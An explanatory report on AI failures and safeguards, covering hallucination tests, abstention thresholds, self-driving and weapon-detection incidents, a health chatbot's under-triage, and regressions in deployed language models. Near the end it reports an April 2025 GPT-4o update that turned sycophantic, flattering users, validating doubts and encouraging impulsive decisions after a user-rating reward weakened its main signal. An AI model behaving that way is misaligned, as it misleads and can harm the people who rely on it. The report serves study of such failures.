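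The 3.1% is reassuring, but it leaves out a lot. *AgenticFinBench* counts a claim as hallucinated only if nothing in the record of the agent's work supports it and outside evidence refutes it. This definition excludes claims that the checkers couldn't resolve. It also excludes false claims that the agent copied from a bad web page, which would mislead a reader just as much. The low rates all come from GPT models in one harness, so these figures don't show how much the harness contributed to them.

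Tests of what a model knows without looking anything up give much worse results. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered a then-record 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, on which it usually guessed when it should have abstained. It gave wrong answers to a little under 39% of all questions. Neither figure predicts how often GPT-5.5 would misstate a return period when given the policy.

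*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) identifies other gaps in current tests. A score for the final answer doesn't show whether the system reached it from sound evidence or by luck. Many tests use a language model as judge, and a judge from the same family as the model under test may share its mistakes. Few tests cover what a system does with a false belief. This last gap is serious for the retailer because its assistant issues refunds.

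A public test also can't include the retailer's policies, its customers' unusual questions or last month's price change. The cheapest useful test is probably a few hundred past customer questions, with answers that staff have checked.

### Controls and their limits

For policies, the retailer can avoid generated wording. Staff write and approve passages on topics such as returns, and the model only chooses which one to display, so it cannot change 30 days to 90. In Moffatt's case, the airline already had an accurate page, and a chatbot that displayed its text would have given the right answer. The model can still choose the wrong passage, such as the one on kettles for a question about mattresses, and somebody has to keep the passages current. An unusual case, such as a toaster received as a gift, bought in a sale and delivered abroad, may fit no passage, and the assistant should then hand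 the customer over to staff.

For other questions, the usual control is retrieval with citations. The software finds relevant documents, and the model answers from them and links to its source. The retailer should limit the search to its own approved documents, each with an expiry date, because a search of the open web can return satire, which some assistants in the EBU study presented as fact. A simple program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears on the cited page. Whether the sentence supports the claim is harder to check, and Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's incorrect statement even though the chatbot linked to a correct page.

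Retrieval can also miss the right page, as it did in many of the applications that Shao and colleagues examined. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to guess may still guess when a search returns nothing useful. The harness should therefore treat an empty search as a reason to abstain, rather than leave the decision to the model.

A second model can check each answer before the customer sees it. It should come from a different model family, so it is less likely to share the first model's errors, and it should see the source documents. But even a good checker raises many false alarms when false answers are rare. The retailer has 10,000 conversations a day, and 50 of them contain a false answer about policy. Suppose the checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 45 false answers and about 498 good ones, so only one flag in 12 is right.

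Staff could review the flagged conversations. Reading about 543 of them a day at three minutes each takes 27 staff hours and costs $814 at $30 an hour. If each false answer costs $20, catching 45 saves $900, slightly more than the review costs. With 6% false alarms, the review would lose money. Staff can't read every conversation, so review makes most sense where an error is expensive, such as in warranty disputes. The reviewer should see the source next to the claim, because a fluent answer alone gives them little to check it against.

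### When to stay silent

Abstention needs a rule for when to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0 and an error costs c points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is greater than zero when p + pc > c, so the system should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 at c = 3 and 0.9 at c = 9. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) Ordinary tests reward guessing because they have no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is zero.

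The retailer can estimate c from its own costs. A correct answer saves three minutes of staff time, worth $1.50, and a false answer about policy costs $20, so c is about 13 and the threshold is 93%. Wrongly telling a customer that a sparking kettle is safe costs $500 on average if, as assumed earlier, one such mistake in 100 leads to a $50,000 injury. That raises the threshold to 99.7%. Nobody is likely to show that an assistant is that reliable about sparking kettles, so the assistant should never answer the question itself.

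The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists refusing a legitimate news question as a separate failure. If declining to answer loses s points, because the customer gives up and shops elsewhere, the threshold for answering falls to (c − s)/(1 + c). With c = 9 and s = 1, the system should answer when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

This assumes that p is the real chance of being right, but the system has only the model's estimate. Suppose c = 9 and a model assigns 95% confidence to a group of answers, of which 80% are right. Under the rule, the model answers. It scores an average of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 point per answer, so the retailer would be better off if it had not answered. An underconfident model withholds answers it should give.

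Telling the model about the penalty doesn't solve this. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the instructions stated the rule, but without the consistency check all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than abstaining from every question. The SimpleQA questions are obscure, so the result would probably be milder for familiar topics, but it's a good reason not to rely on a model's own assessment of its confidence.

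Good calibration on average isn't enough either, because the model may still be unable to distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Suppose four-fifths of the retailer's questions are easy and the model gets 99% of them right, but it gets only 64% of the hard ones right. It is right 92% of the time overall and reports 92% confidence for every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated. Because 92% is above the threshold of 0.9, it answers everything and earns 0.20 points per question. If it could tell the two kinds apart, it would answer only the easy ones and earn 0.72.

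The retailer should therefore measure for itself how confidence relates to accuracy. It can run the model on past questions with checked answers, sort the results by confidence and find the level above which the answers are accurate enough. The confidence score could be the model's own estimate or the share of repeated answers that agree, whichever better separates right answers from wrong ones. Measuring agreement takes more computation because the model has to answer each question several times, and a model can repeat the same mistake. The team should also check difficult topics separately, since accuracy on one topic can be poor even when the average is good.

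The threshold will eventually need updating. Kalai and colleagues reproduce data showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after later training. A new model version may therefore need a new threshold even if it answers more questions correctly. A new product range can also make a new threshold necessary by changing which questions customers ask.

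## Preventing accidents from misread inputs

A confidence score gives little protection when a system has misread its input, and in a car a misreading can kill someone within seconds. If the retailer's assistant mistakes a recalled kettle for the older model, its answer that the kettle is safe may have a confidence score of 99%, because the older model is safe.

### From input to accident

A misread input can turn into an accident through five stages:

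1. Sensing: a camera, radar or text box records something.
2. Classification: software labels it.
3. Prediction: software estimates what will happen next.
4. Action: the system brakes, drives on, raises an alarm or sends a reply.
5. Human response: somebody steps in, or doesn't.

Investigators look for the stage where the error began and the later stages that should have stopped it. Where it began matters because different misreadings need different repairs, as these examples from the invented retailer show.

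| Problem | Example | Useful repair |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensor: the recording is poor | A scratched lens blurs the kettle's model number | Ask for another photograph |
| Out-of-distribution input: it is unlike anything in training or testing | The kettle is a model sold only abroad | Detect that it is unfamiliar and hand over to staff |
| Ambiguous input: a clear recording fits two readings | The photograph shows only a handle that two models share | Ask for another view, and assume the dangerous model until it arrives |
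| Correct reading, wrong meaning | The assistant reads "it sparked" correctly but treats it as an ordinary return | Change the rule that connects the reading to the action |

A better camera would solve the first problem and do nothing for the last.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

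The sensors worked. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The trouble began with classification.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
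| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To predict a path, the software combined an object's past positions with a typical goal for its label. For example, a vehicle in a lane would normally follow that lane. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

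The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid one within the braking limits Uber had set. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it expected the human operator to take over in a real emergency. The system did not warn her when the delay began. When the delay ended, it sounded an alarm and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

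The car could have stopped in time under the same braking limits if it had braked earlier. The limits allowed a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, building up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop under those limits. At that speed it covers 41 metres in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before it would reach the woman. Radar had detected her 3.5 seconds before that point.

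The operator had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the NTSB treated her distraction as a typical case of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut its crews from two people to one, as Fortune (2019) reported.

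Another safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, so the real result might have been worse.

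After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made this claim about a crash its engineers had already studied, so it's weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

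### San Francisco: the wrong response to a collision

Unlike in Tempe, where the errors came before the impact, the worst errors in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 came after it. A hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the engineering firm Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle. The car had almost no time to slow down before it hit her.

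The car stopped, and Cruise says it then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging the woman. She was injured but survived. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) lists three errors behind the second movement: the software lost track of the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* gives more detail on the errors. The woman had fallen out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A camera on the left still showed her feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked her. The software also mistook the frontal impact for a side collision and didn't register that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb. Exponent found no fault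 in the sensors.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape because it clears the road, but it is very dangerous when a person is under the car. The car would probably have stayed still if it had recognised the person's legs or the frontal impact, and it might have had no reason to move if it had identified its own position correctly.

This technical account comes from a firm that GM commissioned, although several regulators also opened investigations. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's response, has both Cruise and GM as clients. Findings that favour the company, such as the claim that the car couldn't have predicted the accident, therefore call for some caution. The software errors are easier to believe, since GM and Cruise had no reason to invent them.

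### Waymo and the school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around such a bus. NHTSA says the car passed close to children getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and the regulator thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

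Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, some cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus drove on because the software judged that they were in its way. These cars had read the input well enough to yield, but then acted on the wrong rule. (Since the trouble appeared with a new release, it was also a regression.)

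The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before declaring a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

The violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted a 20th citation on 1 December. The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were loading and unloading, and says the company refused.

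In a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, the immediate cause was instead a remote worker's wrong answer. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo stopped and asked a worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update dealt with the software's own mistaken decision to move, so it offered no obvious protection against a person's error. The NTSB report is preliminary and gives neither a probable cause nor a reason for the worker's answer. Audacy reports that the agency has since added an incident from 25 March to its investigation.

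Later in 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* says most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion, and publicity may have led schools to report more cases, but the update clearly didn't end the violations.

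Waymo also argues that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, compared with about two dozen by its own cars at the time. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo may well be right, but people drive far more cars in Austin than Waymo does. A fair comparison requires the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus, which neither total includes.

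### Baltimore County: an alert that staff had cancelled

On 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after software raised an alert about him. The school system uses the software, Omnilert, to search camera images for guns. Police handcuffed and searched Allen and, he told The Baltimore Banner, found only a crisp packet.

The company attributed the alert to the lighting on the crisp packet, but Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held a small object near his hip. If the Inspector General is right, training the software on thousands of pictures of crisp packets wouldn't fix the problem.

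People caught the error almost at once. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police facilitator review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
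| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Under the official procedure, the safety office decides whether to call the police, and other staff receive alerts only "for awareness". Fifteen people received this alert. The principal opened it from a text message, enlarged the image and missed the separate message cancelling the alert. According to The Baltimore Banner, the Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

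The reviewers therefore reached the right answer, but the communication around their decision failed. An alarming picture went to people who had no part in the decision, and nothing on it changed when the reviewers rejected the alert. The published timeline doesn't mention anyone asking the safety office about the alert between 7:17 and 7:23.

The school system retrained its staff, which is worth doing but relies on a frightened principal remembering the procedure. It would be safer to hold each alert until a reviewer confirms it, or at least to stamp "cancelled" across the image. The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use the Omnilert app, so that everyone sees an alert in the same form.

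Allen's grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The Inspector General found no bias and said that the software doesn't use race. But software that never receives a person's race can still make more errors about some groups than others, so a comparison of false alarms across groups would be better evidence. The grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software can answer.

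### Why most alarms for rare events are false

The school system's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Weapons are rare, and rarity alone can make most alarms false even when the product works, as it did for the program that checked the retailer's answers.

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 scans, and five of them show a weapon. It detects 95% of weapons (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless scans.

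True alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

False alarms: 999,995 × 0.0001 ≈ 100

Share of alarms that are real: 4.75 / 104.75 ≈ 4.5%

So about one alarm in 22 is real, even though the system correctly clears 99.99% of harmless scans. With a false-alarm rate ten times lower and the same sensitivity, about one alarm in three would be real.

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for each alarm, but that usually lowers sensitivity. If the stricter setting found only 60% of weapons, it would miss two of the five. Human review is often a better way to filter alarms. If reviewers rejected 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the true ones, about five false alarms and 4.5 true ones would remain, so nearly half of the calls to police would be justified. But the reviewers would see about 21 harmless pictures for each real weapon, and might be tempted to cancel alarms by habit.

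A buyer also has to ask what counts as a scan, because even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms if the system scans often. According to the Inspector General's report, there are 9,500 cameras. If a system checked one image per second from each, it would make about 34 million scans an hour, and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour.

### Emergencies described in words

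AI systems can also misread text. A language model can mistake text in a document for an instruction from its user. It can also misjudge how urgent a patient's problem is, even if it interprets every word of the patient's message correctly.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product on triage, which means deciding how soon a patient needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions that varied the surrounding details, which gave 960 answers. In 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

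It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. But it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, or with failing breathing to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message said that friends or family had played down the symptoms.

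The 52% depends on which emergencies the doctors chose to write about, and 16 versions of one case are much less informative than 16 different patients. Real users might also add details in later messages, or leave out a vital one. The contrast between textbook and less typical emergencies is more useful than the overall rate, because a developer who tested only strokes and allergic reactions would have concluded that the product was safe.

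### Testing rare conditions

Repeating a test many times doesn't make up for covering too few situations. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, yet the software had no provision for someone crossing between crosswalks. A better test would vary the person, the light and the place. It would include people pushing a bicycle, using a wheelchair or carrying a mattress, each at night and away from a crossing. Simulation makes these variations easy to test without harming anyone.

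The test should also cover classification failures. Engineers can feed the planning software a wrong or changing label and check that the car still slows down. If Uber had run such a test, it would probably have found that its software discarded an object's movement history whenever the label changed.

These tests cover only the situations the team thinks of. Few people would have proposed a case in which another car throws a pedestrian under the bumper and the software then detects a side collision that never happened. Simulated sensor data also tends to be cleaner than data from a wet street. And the team has to agree on the correct action. At a school bus, that includes staying stopped, so a test that ended once the car stopped would have missed Waymo's fault.

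### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can hand over to a person when an input is unlike its training data, provided it can tell. The model's own confidence is a poor guide. Many image models turn a raw score z for each label into a probability:

probability of a label = e^z for that label / sum of e^z over all labels

Suppose a model can only classify pictures as kettles, toasters or lamps, and a customer sends a picture of a mattress. If the raw scores for those labels are 8, 2 and 1 respectively, the model assigns a 99.7% probability to "kettle". The three probabilities have to add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these".

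Out-of-distribution detection is a separate test of whether an input resembles the training data. One common method converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its features, measures how far this list is from those of the training images, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a chosen limit. Another method runs several separately trained models and flags the inputs on which they disagree.

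Both methods flag some ordinary products and miss some unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar products are rare, most of the photographs that reach staff may show ordinary products, perhaps on an unusual tablecloth. The system may give the unfamiliar products it misses a wrong label with high confidence.

The detector may let dangerous products through. The retailer's recalled kettle looks almost the same as the older model, so its features lie close to those of the training images and it passes, while a harmless novelty kettle shaped like a pineapple is flagged. This method would not have helped with Waymo's August fault either, because a school bus is a familiar object.

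In Tempe, a simpler sign of trouble was that the software kept changing its label for the object. Software could treat any object with an unstable label as a possible pedestrian and slow down early. The car would sometimes brake for a plastic bag, and Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable, but slowing four seconds before a possible collision is much gentler than an emergency stop one second before.

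### Independent sensors

Two sensors help most if they fail for different reasons. If each misses 1% of pedestrians and the misses are independent, both miss 0.01% of pedestrians. If heavy rain instead blinds both sensors in 0.2% of cases, and each independently misses another 0.8%, both miss about 0.21% of pedestrians, roughly 20 times as many.

Sensors that work perfectly can't correct an error in the software that combines their data. Uber's car had lidar, radar and cameras, but they all fed a single system, which discarded the data on the woman's movement. In the Cruise accident, a camera still showed the woman's legs after the lidar had lost her, but the car moved anyway. A separate safeguard needs its own route to the brakes, as Volvo's emergency braking had until Uber's system took over.

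Such a safeguard also raises false alarms, and engineers have to decide which system takes priority when the two disagree. When a car is moving slowly, it seems right to let either system stop it and to require both to agree before it moves again.

### Choosing a safe action under doubt

A system doesn't need the right label if it can choose an action that is acceptable under every plausible reading. This extends the earlier rule for when a language model should stay silent. Let q be the probability that a person is under the car. If waiting costs w and moving with a person underneath costs h, the car should wait whenever

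q × h > w

If blocking a lane for a few minutes does 1 unit of harm and dragging a person does 10,000, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above one in 10,000. A car designed to act only on the most likely interpretation of its inputs would drive off even if that chance were 49%.

The retailer's word filter for reports of dangerous products already follows this rule.

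The rule fails if the system estimates q as zero because it has confidently misread the scene. It also fails when standing still is dangerous. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco during which many Waymo cars blocked streets and the company had to suspend service. One stationary car is an inconvenience, but dozens could delay a fire engine. A whole fleet can also become uncertain at once, because every car runs the same software and meets the same dead traffic lights.

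Engineers have to choose a safe action for each operating condition they have specified, and add a second action for when the first causes trouble. For example, a stopped car that is blocking an ambulance could move a short distance once a sensor or a person has confirmed that nobody is beneath or in front of it.

### Giving people enough time and information

Uber relied on an operator to compensate for software that braked late, but the software's only alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. Nobody can look up, understand a scene and brake in that time. If the software had warned the operator when it first changed its label for the object, she would have had about five seconds, but she would have received many such warnings on every trip and might have learned to ignore them. A second operator would have helped if one of the two had only to watch the road.

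A remote worker has a different problem, because they see only what the car sends them. For a school bus, the worker should have live video from several angles and an "I can't tell" button that keeps the car stopped. "Yes" should be enough to hold the car, but "No" shouldn't release it while the car's cameras still show flashing lights or an extended stop arm. Some cars would then be left waiting behind a bus with a broken stop arm, but that mistake does little harm.

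Staff also need to practise passing on decisions. A school system could send its principals a clearly marked test alert, cancel it two minutes later, and then ring each principal to ask whether it is still active. Anyone who says yes has missed the cancellation, and the school system can change its messages before a real alert brings armed officers to a school.

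## Testing and releasing updates

Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after a new software release. Any release can cause a regression, even one that leaves the model unchanged. But organisations cannot stop releasing updates, because they have to repair faults and replace model versions that providers retire.

### How quality can fall while the model stays the same

A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay fixed until a developer trains it again. The quality of its answers can still change, because the harness determines what text the model receives and the serving stack controls how the calculation runs. The invented retailer's assistant could get worse in at least six ways while its weights stay the same.

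| What changes | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A new line asks for short answers, and the assistant leaves out the exception for faulty goods |
| Memory | The harness trims old messages, and the assistant asks for the order number again |
| Reasoning setting | The model does less work before each answer and misses a conflict between two policies |
| Routing | Some requests go to servers set up for another purpose |
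| Sampling code, which picks each word from the model's probabilities | A bug removes the likeliest word |
| Hardware | Different chips round numbers differently, which tips a close choice between two words |

Pinning the model version protects the retailer from only some of these changes. The retailer controls its own instructions and memory, but a provider that hosts the model also controls the routing, sampling code and hardware.

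The most detailed public accounts of such regressions are two postmortems from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In both, the company describes its own mistakes, and outsiders can't check most of the details.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. One, a routing fault, began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for long inputs of up to a million tokens. After engineers made a routine change on 29 August to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, far more short requests went to the long-input servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The postmortem doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

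The corrupted output came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The compiler fault was much harder to find. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, and sampling code then picks one at random from the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that this code sometimes dropped the most likely token. The model calculated its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, converted some steps to 32 bits. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most likely could produce different results, and the token was lost. Anthropic added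 a workaround.

On 26 August 2025, engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround because they believed they no longer needed it. The workaround had been hiding another bug, in the approximate method the code used to save time when finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results.

Code that drops a single token can cause many errors, even when the model's weights haven't changed. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "You can return it within" and gives "30", the correct answer, a probability of 97%, "14" a probability of 2% and "90" a probability of 1%. If the code drops "30", the system picks "14" two times in three and "90" the rest of the time, so it is always wrong instead of right 97% of the time.

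The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, but never reproduced it in Sonnet 4. The company reversed the change for all three models and switched to an exact method, which by then was only slightly less efficient.

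Anthropic had already been running benchmarks and safety tests, checking outputs by hand and releasing changes to small canary groups. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because their scores varied too much by chance. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

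Users noticed the drop in Claude's quality before Anthropic did. They began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. By late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were widely sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and Anthropic investigated because the reports persisted. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

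Anthropic's early announcements were also too reassuring. In a status notice quoted on 9 September by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, the company said that the Sonnet 4 fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests and was resolved. According to the later postmortem, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, and the routing repair was not finished until 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and 18 September on Amazon's.

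Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which is the right response to a fault that existed only there. It also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

### A search that missed a fault

In October 2025, the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated similar complaints and found several small causes rather than one large one (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). Some older hardware performed slightly worse. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and quality fell with each summary in a session. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a sampling bug made answers switch language mid-sentence.

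The team removed the old hardware and improved the summaries. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off. Sixty independent flags allow about a billion billion combinations, too many for anyone to test.

The search missed another regression. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces it to a change that OpenAI merged on 30 September 2025, and he reported it on 8 January 2026. According to Fitch, Codex fell back to another way of working without an obvious error message, but only in release builds and only on computers set up in certain ways. This is one developer's account of his own discovery, but a test on a developer's own build would have missed such a fault however many cases the test contained.

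### Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, came out in April 2026 after more than a month of complaints about the coding agent. This time the faults were in the harness, so companies that called the models directly through Anthropic's API weren't affected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because, at high effort, the model sometimes worked for so long before replying that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company judged the decline worth accepting. Users disagreed, but most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

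On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to how Claude Code handles old reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning so that later replies can take account of why the agent made each edit. It also reuses stored calculations to save money, but these expire when a user is away for a while. Engineers therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its current course, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the deletions also prevented the reuse of stored calculations, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits so quickly.

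This bug got past human and automated code review, several layers of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which short tests don't include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the related code for context, while Opus 4.6 didn't. This result is encouraging, but the reviewers already knew the code contained a serious bug, and the postmortem doesn't include Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on sound code.

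On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. When engineers later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the limits on 20 April. One evaluation in a large set is likely to fall by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the score fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

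The company has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model separately and to have more of its staff use the exact version the public gets. Changes that might make answers worse will go out gradually, after a waiting period.

It is fair to ask how far to trust this account. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Many users suspected Anthropic of rationing scarce computing power, but it replied that the problems had "specific technical causes". The bug that deleted reasoning fits that explanation well, since it wasted computation. The lower effort setting is more ambiguous because it reduces both waiting time and computation, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered to the decision.

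An Anthropic account also said that "the models themselves didn't regress", as Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports. This is true of the weights, but it doesn't help users whose code got worse.

We don't know how much code quality fell. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop, a figure Nolan takes from Forbes. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which measures the effect of one instruction on one evaluation.

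### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, with a regression caused by training. The model became sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

This kind of training uses several reward signals to score the model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

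In an invented example, a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher total, 0.78 to 0.58, if the main signal counts for 80%, but the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.60, if each signal counts for half.

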